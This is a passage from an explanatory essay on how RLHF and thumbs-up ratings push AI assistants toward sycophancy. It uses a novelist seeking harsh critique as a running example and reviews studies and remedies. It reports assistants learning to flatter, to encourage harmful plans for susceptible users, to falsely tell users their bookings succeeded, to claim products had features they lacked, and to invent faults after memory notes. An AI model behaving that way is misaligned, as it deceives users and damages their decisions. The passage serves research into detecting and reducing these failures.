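Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed what the last stage of training does with such scores. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They study an idealised version in which the developer wants high scores but also wants the assistant to stay close to its earlier behaviour. The best compromise is:

new chance of a reply ∝ old chance × exp(β × score)

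The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and β is larger when the training pushes harder for high scores. Suppose that before this stage the assistant would send the novelist the vague reply 30% of the time and the critique 70% of the time. The table shows how often it would send the vague reply afterwards.

| Training pressure (β) | If people choose on merit | If people also penalise criticism |
|---|---|---|
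| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 14% | 39% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 76% |
| 10 | Almost never | 96% |

If people choose on merit, training almost eliminates the vague reply. If they penalise criticism, training can lead the assistant to send a reply 96% of the time even if that reply won only 60% of comparisons. Real training only approximates this formula, and an assistant can write many more than two replies, but the effect would be in the same direction.

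More generally, Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when replies that show it have a higher average value of exp(β × score) than the assistant's other replies. Training therefore amplifies a bias in the scores but doesn't create one. How common the behaviour becomes also depends on how often the assistant showed it before training. If the assistant had sent the vague reply once in a thousand times, a β of 5 would raise this to about seven in a thousand.

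Strong training also gives extra weight to the highest scores, so a few unusually charming flattering replies could push the assistant towards flattery even if critiques scored higher on average. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that score gaps favouring agreement were common and that score gaps changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. They define sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief, which is different from softening a critique, but the mathematics applies to any behaviour that can be measured in a reply.

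### Why asking for honesty may not help

A reward model scores each reply together with its prompt, so the novelist's request for brutal honesty can affect the scores. But the request helps the critique only if it raises the critique's score relative to the vague reply's, because only the difference between the two scores affects the result. If her request raised both scores equally, the vague reply would still win 60% of comparisons.

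Asking for brutal honesty helps only if the people who ask deduct fewer points for criticism. If they still deduct 1.4 points, the reward model learns to score vague approval above a critique even when the user asked for brutal honesty, and training makes the assistant more likely to respond that way. In this example, the critique wins most comparisons only if the penalty is below one point. If asking halved the penalty to 0.7, the vague reply would still win 43% of comparisons.

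An assistant could also learn to appear to honour the request without doing so. A reply that opens with "Here is the brutal truth" and then mentions two small faults sounds honest and hurts very little, so people might rate it above both of the others.

Some evidence suggests that a request for honesty can change a reward model's scores. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took the reward model Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2. Before each dialogue it scored, they inserted a request for truthful answers and the assistant's agreement to give them. When they picked the best of several replies using these scores, the chosen replies were less sycophantic than those chosen using the ordinary scores.

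However, they added the request after the reward model had been trained, and the model had probably already learned from other text that truthful answers suit such requests. They didn't test a reward model trained on ratings from people who had asked for the truth and then gave truthful answers lower ratings.

### What people's choices reward

The same paper is the best-known early study of whether human ratings encourage sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and their co-authors took 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful reply. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases or preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features. People also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's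 chance of being chosen by more than about 6%.

In another test, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked the agreeing replies from thousands of attempts. The results suggest that critics who give no reasons lose to flatterers far more often than critics who explain themselves.

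During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, its feedback on arguments depended increasingly on whether the user liked them, and it repeated more of users' mistakes. But using the same reward model to pick the best of several replies reduced some kinds of sycophancy. The assistant was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so that training can't have been the only cause.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families to find where the behaviour starts. The versions ranged from models that could only predict text to finished releases. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from the earliest versions and present in every later one. The later stages include fine-tuning on example replies as well as training on people's preferences,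 so this doesn't show that ratings caused the behaviour.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a larger study of people's choices, gives reason to doubt that people reward flattery in general. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user is often correct. They used an AI grader to judge how far each reply in three datasets validated the user's claims, and whether those claims deserved it. The table compares the reply people chose with the one they rejected.

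| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen reply agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid raters, as if the request were theirs | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users comparing AI models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of comparisons in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The 59% doesn't show the same bias as the 60% in the novelist's example, because in many of these comparisons the more agreeable reply was also the better one.

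When users made valid claims about their own actions or work, people favoured the more agreeable reply by 15.1 points in HH-RLHF and 11.5 in Chatbot Arena. A writer who correctly says that her quarrel scene works should be told so. The preference is harder to excuse when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. For those claims, people favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but only 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment they favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3. The pressure towards unwarranted agreement therefore depends on the subject, on who is choosing, and on how the researchers put the question.

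People's preference for agreement was also weaker when the user had shown that they were open to disagreement. Asking for honest criticism is one way to show this, so the penalty for criticism may be smaller when the user asked for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't report how much an explicit request would reduce the penalty.

These average results are reassuring, but a reward model takes the prompt into account, so it can learn a strong preference for agreement in one kind of conversation and none in others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a dataset full of valid claims could teach a reward model that agreement is good in general. Most of them work at Meta, which trains its own assistants. Their AI grader agreed with the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test cases.

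Inappropriate agreement can also come from sources other than human ratings. In the same paper, the researchers trained a small model with an AI judge in place of people. When the judge's instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy, the model's rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than when they played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 finished models, with no further training.

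### Strangers' ratings and users' ratings

Probably few of the choices in these datasets come from people reacting to criticism of their own work. The raters in HH-RLHF chose as if they had written the request, and Sharma, Tong and their co-authors asked people about misconceptions that those people did not hold. A paid rater comparing two critiques of a stranger's chapter, like the outsiders at NeurIPS, has little reason to take 1.4 points off the harsher one.

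Paid raters have other weaknesses. One who skims the chapter can't tell whether the two sisters sound alike, and may choose the longer or more polished critique. In the novelist's example, careful paid raters might choose the vague reply about 27% of the time, and careless ones closer to half the time. The 60% figure applies to writers judging criticism of their own chapters, who are also the people pressing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

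Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what could happen if developers trained directly on such ratings. They used other AI models to simulate users, and repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some simulated users wanted support for harmful plans, such as taking drugs again. Others asked the assistant to book a ticket. The booking tool failed, and these users tended to react badly if the assistant admitted it.

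Within a few rounds, the assistant had learned to encourage the harmful plans and tell users that their bookings had succeeded. It also learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while treating everyone else normally. Standard tests for sycophancy often failed to detect the change.

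An assistant might similarly learn which writers give criticism low ratings and flatter only them. Tests with writers who take criticism well would then miss the flattery. But Williams and colleagues chose how the simulated users would react, and acknowledge that some of the reactions are unrealistic. Their experiments show what an assistant can learn from ratings that reward harm, but not how often real users give such ratings.

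Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would give a reply a heart, called a Love Reaction. They then trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in how much weight this reward had alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In Meta's test with real users, replies got 9.7% more hearts with a weight of 0.1 than with no weight, and 28% more with a weight of 0.3.

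The replies also became more positive and "bubbly", and stronger training could produce repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Helpfulness and safety scores fell somewhat. The heart model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal.

Only about 0.1% of replies got a heart, and Han and colleagues treated every other reply as a negative example. So a critique that a writer found painful but extremely useful would usually have counted the same as a useless one. The researchers didn't measure criticism or flattery, but a writer who has just learned that her opening is slow is unlikely to give the reply a heart.

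### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known case of an assistant becoming more sycophantic is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account a few days later, it explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses"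 and probably amplified the shift.

OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users looked positive, and OpenAI released the update. Such trials track thumbs ratings, among other measures, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups was likely to do well in them.

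OpenAI is describing its own mistake and calls its explanation an early assessment. It doesn't say how much of the change came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it suspects that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can also make sycophancy worse in some cases. The account is good evidence that developers have trained on users' ratings and that OpenAI considered them part of the problem, but weaker evidence that they were the main cause.

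The novelist's example can show how a weaker signal from paid raters might matter. Suppose careful paid raters score the critique one point above the vague reply, writers score it 0.4 points below, and the developer trains on a weighted average of the two. The vague reply comes out ahead only if the writers' ratings get more than about 71% of the weight. But if the paid raters can hardly tell the two replies apart and score the critique only 0.2 points higher, and the writers' score drops by the same amount, to 1.2 points below, a weight of about 15% is enough. On these invented figures, users' ratings would do the most damage where a stranger finds it hardest to judge the critique.

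Thumbs ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude show a similar problem. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an AI classifier to find conversations that could lead users to false beliefs or to decisions that didn't fit their values. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, and did the same for conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice or judgement, often with signs of regret.

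Users may therefore mark a reply down when they notice that it has harmed them, but the novelist would rate a flattering critique long before she could notice any harm. An assistant trained on these ratings doesn't automatically learn this pattern, however. When the researchers tested one of Anthropic's standard reward models on 360 prompts written to invite harmful replies, using it to choose replies didn't substantially change how many were harmful.

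### Who leaves a rating

Most people never rate a reply. In one chat tool for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs ratings on about 0.6% of users' turns and in 2% of conversations. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), the people who do rate are mostly very satisfied or very dissatisfied, so a simple average of their ratings can be 40 to 50 percentage points away from the system's true quality.

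Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant sends honest critiques to 1,000 writers, and 700 are mildly pleased, 100 are delighted and 200 are hurt. If 1% of the mildly pleased writers leave a rating and 10% of the others do, the developer receives 17 thumbs-ups and 20 thumbs-downs. Only 46% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of the writers were pleased. If delighted writers were the most likely to rate, the ratings would instead overstate how many writers were pleased.

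Developers can also look for feedback in what users type next, such as "great job" or "that's wrong". In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of conversations and found that feedback was common in longer ones, but little of it was positive. Some users praised harmful replies that the model should have refused to give. Training an assistant to repeat whatever earned praise could therefore make it worse.

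Complaints may be more useful than praise. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, gave AI models replies that real users had complained about and asked them to write better ones. A large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without seeing the complaint and 89% with it, and a small model's rate rose from 26% to 53%. An AI judge decided whether each problem was fixed, and on these conversations it agreed only weakly with a human. The gains were similar for simulated complaints about errors the researchers had planted, and the judge was much more reliable there.

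A complaint such as "you missed that the older sister is selling the house" gives a model a specific error to correct, which a two-star rating doesn't. It also shows whether the correction applies to other users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' classifier labeled only 47.9% of the feedback it found as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. Missing the sale would be an error in any critique of that chapter. But if the novelist gave two stars because she wanted to hear only about her dialogue, training on that rating could make the assistant say less about slow openings to writers who want to hear about them.

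## Ways to honour a request for criticism when ratings punish it

The novelist asked for brutal honesty and then gave it two stars, so the assistant's developer has conflicting evidence about what she wants. Before choosing which ratings to collect or train on, the developer has to decide how much weight to give her request and how much to give her rating.

### The request or the rating

Developers often train assistants to satisfy users' preferences, an approach that Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference matching. They argue that it gives no clear instruction when a person's preferences change or conflict. One way to settle the novelist's case is to treat the rating as her true wish:

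1. What people do is better evidence of what they want than what they say.
2. When she rated the critique she had read it, whereas when she asked for it she could only imagine it.
3. She rated it poorly.
4. So she didn't want this kind of critique.

People's actions are not always better evidence of what they want than their words. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model online platforms that infer what users want from what they click on and watch. In their model, people act partly on impulse and partly on considered aims, and the platform has data only on the resulting behaviour. A platform can therefore increase the time people spend on it while making them worse off by their own standards. A star rating that a writer gives while upset could mislead a developer in the same way.

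A related problem is that behaviour doesn't show how well a person is pursuing her aims. A developer would see the same two-star rating from a writer who wanted reassurance and rated calmly as from one who wanted criticism and rated while hurt. Tan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that makes this point formally. Even favouring the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour can't rule out absurd ones, such as that she is trying to get the opposite of what she wants.

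Someone who trusts the rating can reply that the request is also behaviour, and may not show what the novelist wanted. She may have asked for brutality to look serious, or to get praise she could believe. If she gave two stars to ten honest critiques over a year, including some she had calmly reread before rating, it would be stubborn to insist that she had wanted them. This is a good reason to take a long run of low ratings seriously, but it gives little weight to a single one.

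The opposite view is that the request expresses her considered wish:

1. When someone's wishes conflict, the one she formed calmly and for a reason should count for more.
2. She made her request calmly, because she wanted to send the chapter to literary agents.
3. She gave her rating while she was hurt.
4. So the developer should follow the request.

Someone who asks for criticism and then rates it badly is like a runner who asks her flatmate to wake her at six and swears at him when he does. He should probably still wake her the next day, unless she cancels the arrangement when she is fully awake.

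But the novelist knew less when she asked for a brutal critique than when she rated it. She may never have received one before, and that evening she learned that it made her miserable. Tan and colleagues count this kind of learning as an ordinary reason for preferences to change. Some researchers propose that AI systems should aim at what people would want if they were better informed, and by that standard her rating could be a better guide than her request.

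A defender of the request can answer that the writer has learned how the critique felt, not whether it helped, and that she can judge it best after she has rewritten the chapter. That is a fair answer, but it gives authority to her later judgement instead of her request. It also doesn't cover every change of mind. Suppose she decides over the winter that she writes for pleasure and no longer wants to publish. Tan and colleagues point out that a change like this doesn't make a person's preferences better informed. The assistant should still stop being brutal if she says she has changed her mind.

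The remaining view is that the request and the rating are both partial evidence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives some support for this. It argues that people have preferences at several levels and over different periods, that they form some of them while using an AI system, and that it is unclear which level should have authority. A user's aims influence both what she asks for and how she rates the response, but her wish to look serious can also affect the request, and hurt feelings can affect the rating. Because these other influences differ, a developer should learn more from both signals together than from either one alone.

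A small calculation, with invented figures, shows how much one rating might add. Suppose 70% of writers who ask for brutal honesty want it even when it hurts, and the other 30% mainly want reassurance. Half of the first group give an accurate but painful critique two stars or fewer, and so do 80% of the second. After seeing the low rating, the developer should lower its estimate that this writer wanted honesty from 70% to 59%:

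0.7 × 0.5 ÷ (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.59

The estimate has moved in the direction of the rating, but honesty is still the better guess.

Nobody has said how much weight to give a request for criticism and how much to give the ratings. A developer that earns more when users are pleased has a reason to weight ratings heavily and call the result balanced. One safeguard is to decide in advance how each signal will be used. Developers could use the request to decide whether the assistant reports serious faults, and the ratings to adjust how it words them and how many it reports at once.

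Tan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant rather than the user's preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. A good editor, for example, keeps pointing out faults to a client who winces, but apologises if her criticism was contemptuous. This approach fits the novelist's case well, though people will disagree about what a good assistant would do in harder cases.

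For a single two-star rating, it seems most defensible to treat both the request and the rating as partial evidence. This also gives developers a reason to look for better evidence than a star rating.

### Ratings from other people

The simplest remedy is to have somebody else rate the critique. Authors at NeurIPS strongly tended to favour reviews that recommended acceptance, and outsiders did not share that strong tendency. Tan and colleagues note that paid raters usually judge a reply against a standard, such as how well it follows instructions, rather than by what they would like for themselves. One such standard is whether the reply is a good answer to a writer who asked for brutal honesty.

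Outsiders can partly tell a good critique from a bad one. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers wrote a fictitious medical manuscript with known flaws, collected reviews of it, and asked editors to rate the reviews. The editors' ratings were somewhat correlated with the number of flaws each reviewer found.

The choice of raters also matters for AI assistants. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how strongly people favoured the more agreeable reply when the user's claim had low or high stakes. Between low and high stakes, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Chatbot Arena's users but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points among HH-RLHF's paid raters. People with something at stake may want agreement most when a mistake would hurt them most. The two datasets contain different conversations, however, so something other than having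 a stake may explain the difference.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend collecting preferences from more representative groups of people. They also recommend rebalancing the data before training, so that the pressure to agree isn't concentrated in cases where the user needs correcting.

Outside raters can't help when only the recipient knows what she needs. A rater who doesn't know that a novelist has already decided to cut her first six pages may praise a critique that is mostly about them. Developers could reduce this problem by showing raters the whole request and a sentence from the user about her aims. Raters' disagreements and their preference for long reviews would still be problems.

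### Ratings given later

A developer could also delay the ratings. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that someone who rates advice immediately is partly rating her own forecast of the outcome, which the adviser can influence. If making people optimistic earns good ratings, an assistant will learn to do it. They propose showing raters a simulated outcome first, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

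Researchers trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, a larger AI model played a customer who needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products had it. The same model rated the chatbot. One chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and another from ratings given after the customer found out, for example, that the television wasn't 8K. The chatbot that learned from immediate ratings started falsely claiming that products had the feature.

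Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots with 200 people, who rated the chatbot once before and once after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The results were:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
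| Regret rate, from whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. People's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were nearly the same, although one of them led people into much worse decisions.

This is the most encouraging test of any remedy here, but a shopper can find out for certain that her television isn't 8K, whereas the novelist can't look up whether her opening is slow. To simulate the outcome for her, an AI model would have to predict how literary agents would respond to the chapter, and it could be wrong. Liang and colleagues answer a version of this worry by arguing that errors in the simulation don't depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading her. This removes an incentive to flatter, but it doesn't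 make the simulation accurate about fiction.

Waiting for a real outcome has other drawbacks. Few users will come back three months later to rate a critique. Those who do may have forgotten its most serious criticism, as people in Zimmermann's experiment forgot bad news about their test results. Luck also affects their ratings. If an agent turns the novelist down because he has just sold a similar book, she may blame a critic who was right.

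### Separate questions

A rating form could ask "Was it accurate?" and "Did you like it?" separately, so that a writer can record that a critique was both painful and true. A developer could decide how much each answer counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a critique scores 5 for accuracy and 2 for enjoyment, while a vague, approving reply scores 3 and 5. With equal weights, the vague reply scores higher overall, 4 to 3.5. With 80% of the weight on accuracy, the critique scores higher, 4.4 to 3.4. The two tie when accuracy has 60% of the weight.

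A developer could also give accuracy more weight whenever somebody asks for criticism. Tan and colleagues discuss training a separate reward model for each value and combining their scores differently depending on the context, which a user might set by choosing a mode. They warn that such a system could learn to manipulate the context. An assistant might, for instance, nudge a writer towards asking for encouragement because that would make high scores easier to earn.

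Asking separate questions doesn't remove the bias. Authors at NeurIPS gave higher ratings to reviews that recommended acceptance, even when rating specific qualities, and confident students in the crossfire experiment found criticism inaccurate as well as unpleasant. Separate questions would therefore help most with writers who already have doubts.

Questions whose answers someone else can check would probably work better than ratings. The form could list the critic's comments and ask the novelist to mark any that are wrong and cite the line that shows it. She could do this if the critic had overlooked a character, such as the sister who is selling the house, but not if the comment was correct.

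### Comparing the drafts

A developer could also ignore what people say about the critique and measure whether the work got better. Readers who don't know which draft came first could score both, and the developer would credit the critic with the difference.

This is close to what a user who wants to improve is asking for, but the gains can be too small to distinguish one critic from another, as happened with Naveed and Fain's emails. A first chapter might leave more room for improvement, but its readers would need more patience.

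Writers who give up are a greater problem, because they don't produce a second draft. Suppose 50 out of 100 writers revise after a blunt critique and improve by an average of 1 point, while 80 out of 100 revise after a warmer one and improve by an average of 0.7. The blunt critic looks better if the developer counts only the writers who revised. If the developer counts all 100, the warmer critic is slightly ahead, with an average improvement of 0.56 points against 0.50. These figures are invented, but a developer with real ones would also have to choose which writers to count.

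An assistant trained on the difference between drafts could also learn to rewrite a chapter for its author, because that is the quickest way to improve it. The author would learn little from this and may not want it. Like the calculus professors whose students did well in the current exam and worse afterwards, the assistant would get credit for this chapter while the author did worse on the next.

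### Correcting the ratings afterwards

Developers could keep the ratings they already have and try to remove the effect of the verdict. Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations*, designed a method for this with students who rate their teachers and authors who rate their reviewers. They treat each rating as a sum:

rating = quality of the critic + bias from the verdict + noise

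Nobody knows how large the bias is, but the method needs only its direction. It assumes that people who received a worse verdict are no more biased in the critic's favour than people who received a better one. It then looks for the qualities and biases that make this total as small as possible, subject to that ordering:

sum of (rating − quality − bias)² + λ × sum of (bias)²

A higher value of λ (lambda) makes the method attribute less of the ratings to bias. If λ is zero, only the ordering limits how much it attributes to bias. If λ is infinite, it attributes nothing to bias, and each critic's quality is the average rating.

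Here is an illustrative case with two critics, each of whom four writers have rated out of seven:

| Critic | Ratings after an unfavourable verdict | Ratings after a favourable verdict | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Lenient | 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 |

Their averages are the same. But if both critics were worth 3.5, the writer who gave the strict critic a 4 after an unfavourable verdict would have a bias of +0.5. The writer who gave the lenient critic a 3 after a favourable verdict would have a bias of −0.5. That breaks the assumed ordering, because the writer with bad news would be more biased in her critic's favour. The smallest adjustment that fixes this raises the strict critic to 4 and lowers the lenient one to 3, which makes both of those biases zero. Larger values of λ make the adjustment smaller:

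| λ | Strict critic | Lenient critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.25 | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 3.40 |
| Infinite | 3.50 | 3.50 |

To choose λ, Wang and colleagues set aside about half of the ratings and estimate qualities and biases from the rest. They give each set-aside rating the bias of the nearest remaining rating in the ordering, then use the λ that best predicts the set-aside ratings. Eight ratings would be far too few for this to work well.

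Given enough ratings and certain conditions, the method provably finds the right answer when there is only bias or only noise. In simulations, it beat the plain average when bias was large and unevenly spread among the people being rated, but did worse when there was only noise. The test closest to real data combined grades from a university statistics course with artificially generated ratings.

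The method is particularly error-prone when one critic is nearly always harsh and another nearly always kind. It can then treat ordinary noise as bias and give the harsh critic undeserved credit. Wang and colleagues recommend using it alongside other measures and checking separately that the assumed ordering is true.

The method is also better suited to comparing versions of an assistant than to training one. A developer with thousands of ratings for each version could sort the replies by whether their verdict was favourable and estimate which version gives better critiques. But the method needs many ratings of the same thing, and most replies get at most one.

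### How users can ask for bluntness now

A user can ask for blunt criticism in the message itself, as the novelist did. ChatGPT and similar assistants offer custom instructions, which apply to every new conversation. By late 2025, ChatGPT also offered preset personalities, including one called Candid.

AI developers have published rules that apply to requests for criticism. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, includes a section against sycophancy. In a 2025 version, OpenAI told its models to give constructive feedback when a user asks for a critique, and to act as a firm sounding board instead of handing out praise. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, a similar document for its Claude models, users can ask for blunt or harsh feedback that Claude wouldn't give by default, and Claude should be tactful without being dishonest.

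Both companies' written rules therefore give a request for criticism a good deal of authority, but models may not follow them. Naveed and Fain's default assistant, an OpenAI model, tended to soften its feedback to authors.

A single level of bluntness wouldn't suit everyone. *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests how well assistants adapt to individual users. It uses profiles of 50 simulated users, each with a conversation style made up of nine features, including feedback style and directness, which has options such as "always direct". One user might want faults stated flatly, while another wants some encouragement first. An AI model generated the profiles, so they illustrate how people could differ but can't show how many real people want each style.

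Most of the assistants Rahman and colleagues tested adapted little or not at all over ten sessions with each simulated user. Remembering facts about the user didn't guarantee a higher likability score. The seven qualities that make up the score include humour, formality and length, but not whether the assistant gave as much criticism as the user wanted. An assistant could therefore score well and still be too soft for a user who wants harsh feedback.

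### When the assistant invents faults

An assistant that remembers a request for harsh criticism can also take it too far. Some assistants now write notes about a user and load them in later conversations. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested how these notes affect feedback on later work, using five of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

In one experiment, a scripted user described being let down by easy reassurance, such as someone approving a report without checking it, and said she was frustrated at not being corrected. The model saved a note about her. In a new conversation, she asked it to comment briefly on an argument she had written. Two AI judges rated all 40 arguments in this test as sound.

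Without a note, the Claude models claimed to find a flaw in at most 4% of the sound arguments. With one, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 65%, Opus 4.7 in 61%, Fable 5 in 54% and Opus 4.8 in 46%. The note had only a slight effect on GPT-5.6. In one example, a student had asked for strict feedback after a bad semester, and Opus 4.7 later accused her of attacking a straw man in a sound business argument. Without the note, it had praised the same passage for rejecting a false choice.

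After a user asked for blunt critique of his arguments, Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself the instruction "Prioritize finding what's wrong over acknowledging what's right." When it had notes based on requests like his, it marked down a mathematical proof in six of ten attempts, although human graders had given the proof full marks. It never marked the proof down without a note.

The test closest to the novelist's situation used pairs of poems. The user claimed to have written one poem in each pair and asked which was better. Opus 4.7 chose the user's poem 55% of the time without a note and 24% of the time with one. Notes from users who had asked for kindness made all five Claude models more likely to prefer the user's weaker poem.

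Liang and colleagues describe two ways this happens. The model may write a note broader than the request, or apply a narrow note too widely. They designed the tests to provoke the failure, so the percentages don't show how often it happens to real users. They suggest that a note should record the occasion it came from, and that a model should treat it as evidence about the user instead of an order. They also recommend testing what models do with notes, because even notes that looked narrow led to mistakes in the experiments on risky actions.

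A request for brutal honesty should make the assistant mention faults more readily and more bluntly, without changing its view of which faults exist. If a novelist sends a chapter that works and asks for brutality, the assistant should say that it works, and perhaps mention a minor fault such as a misplaced comma.

Invented faults also complicate the remedies. A writer is right to give two stars to a critique full of them, and a developer that attributes every low rating of a harsh critique to hurt feelings will miss the problem. Wang and colleagues' method could make this worse, because an assistant that invents faults gives more unfavourable verdicts, and the method may discount some of the resulting low ratings.

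Developers could test directly whether an assistant invents faults when asked for harsh criticism. They would plant five faults in some good chapters, leave others untouched, and ask for either an ordinary or a brutal critique. If the assistant finds three of the five after an ordinary request and all five after a brutal one, without inventing any, the brutal request has made it more candid. If it also reports six faults in the untouched chapters, the request has made it less accurate, and a writer would have no easy way to tell which faults to ignore. The test would be hardest to run on matters of taste, where experienced editors would disagree about whether some of the six were faults.
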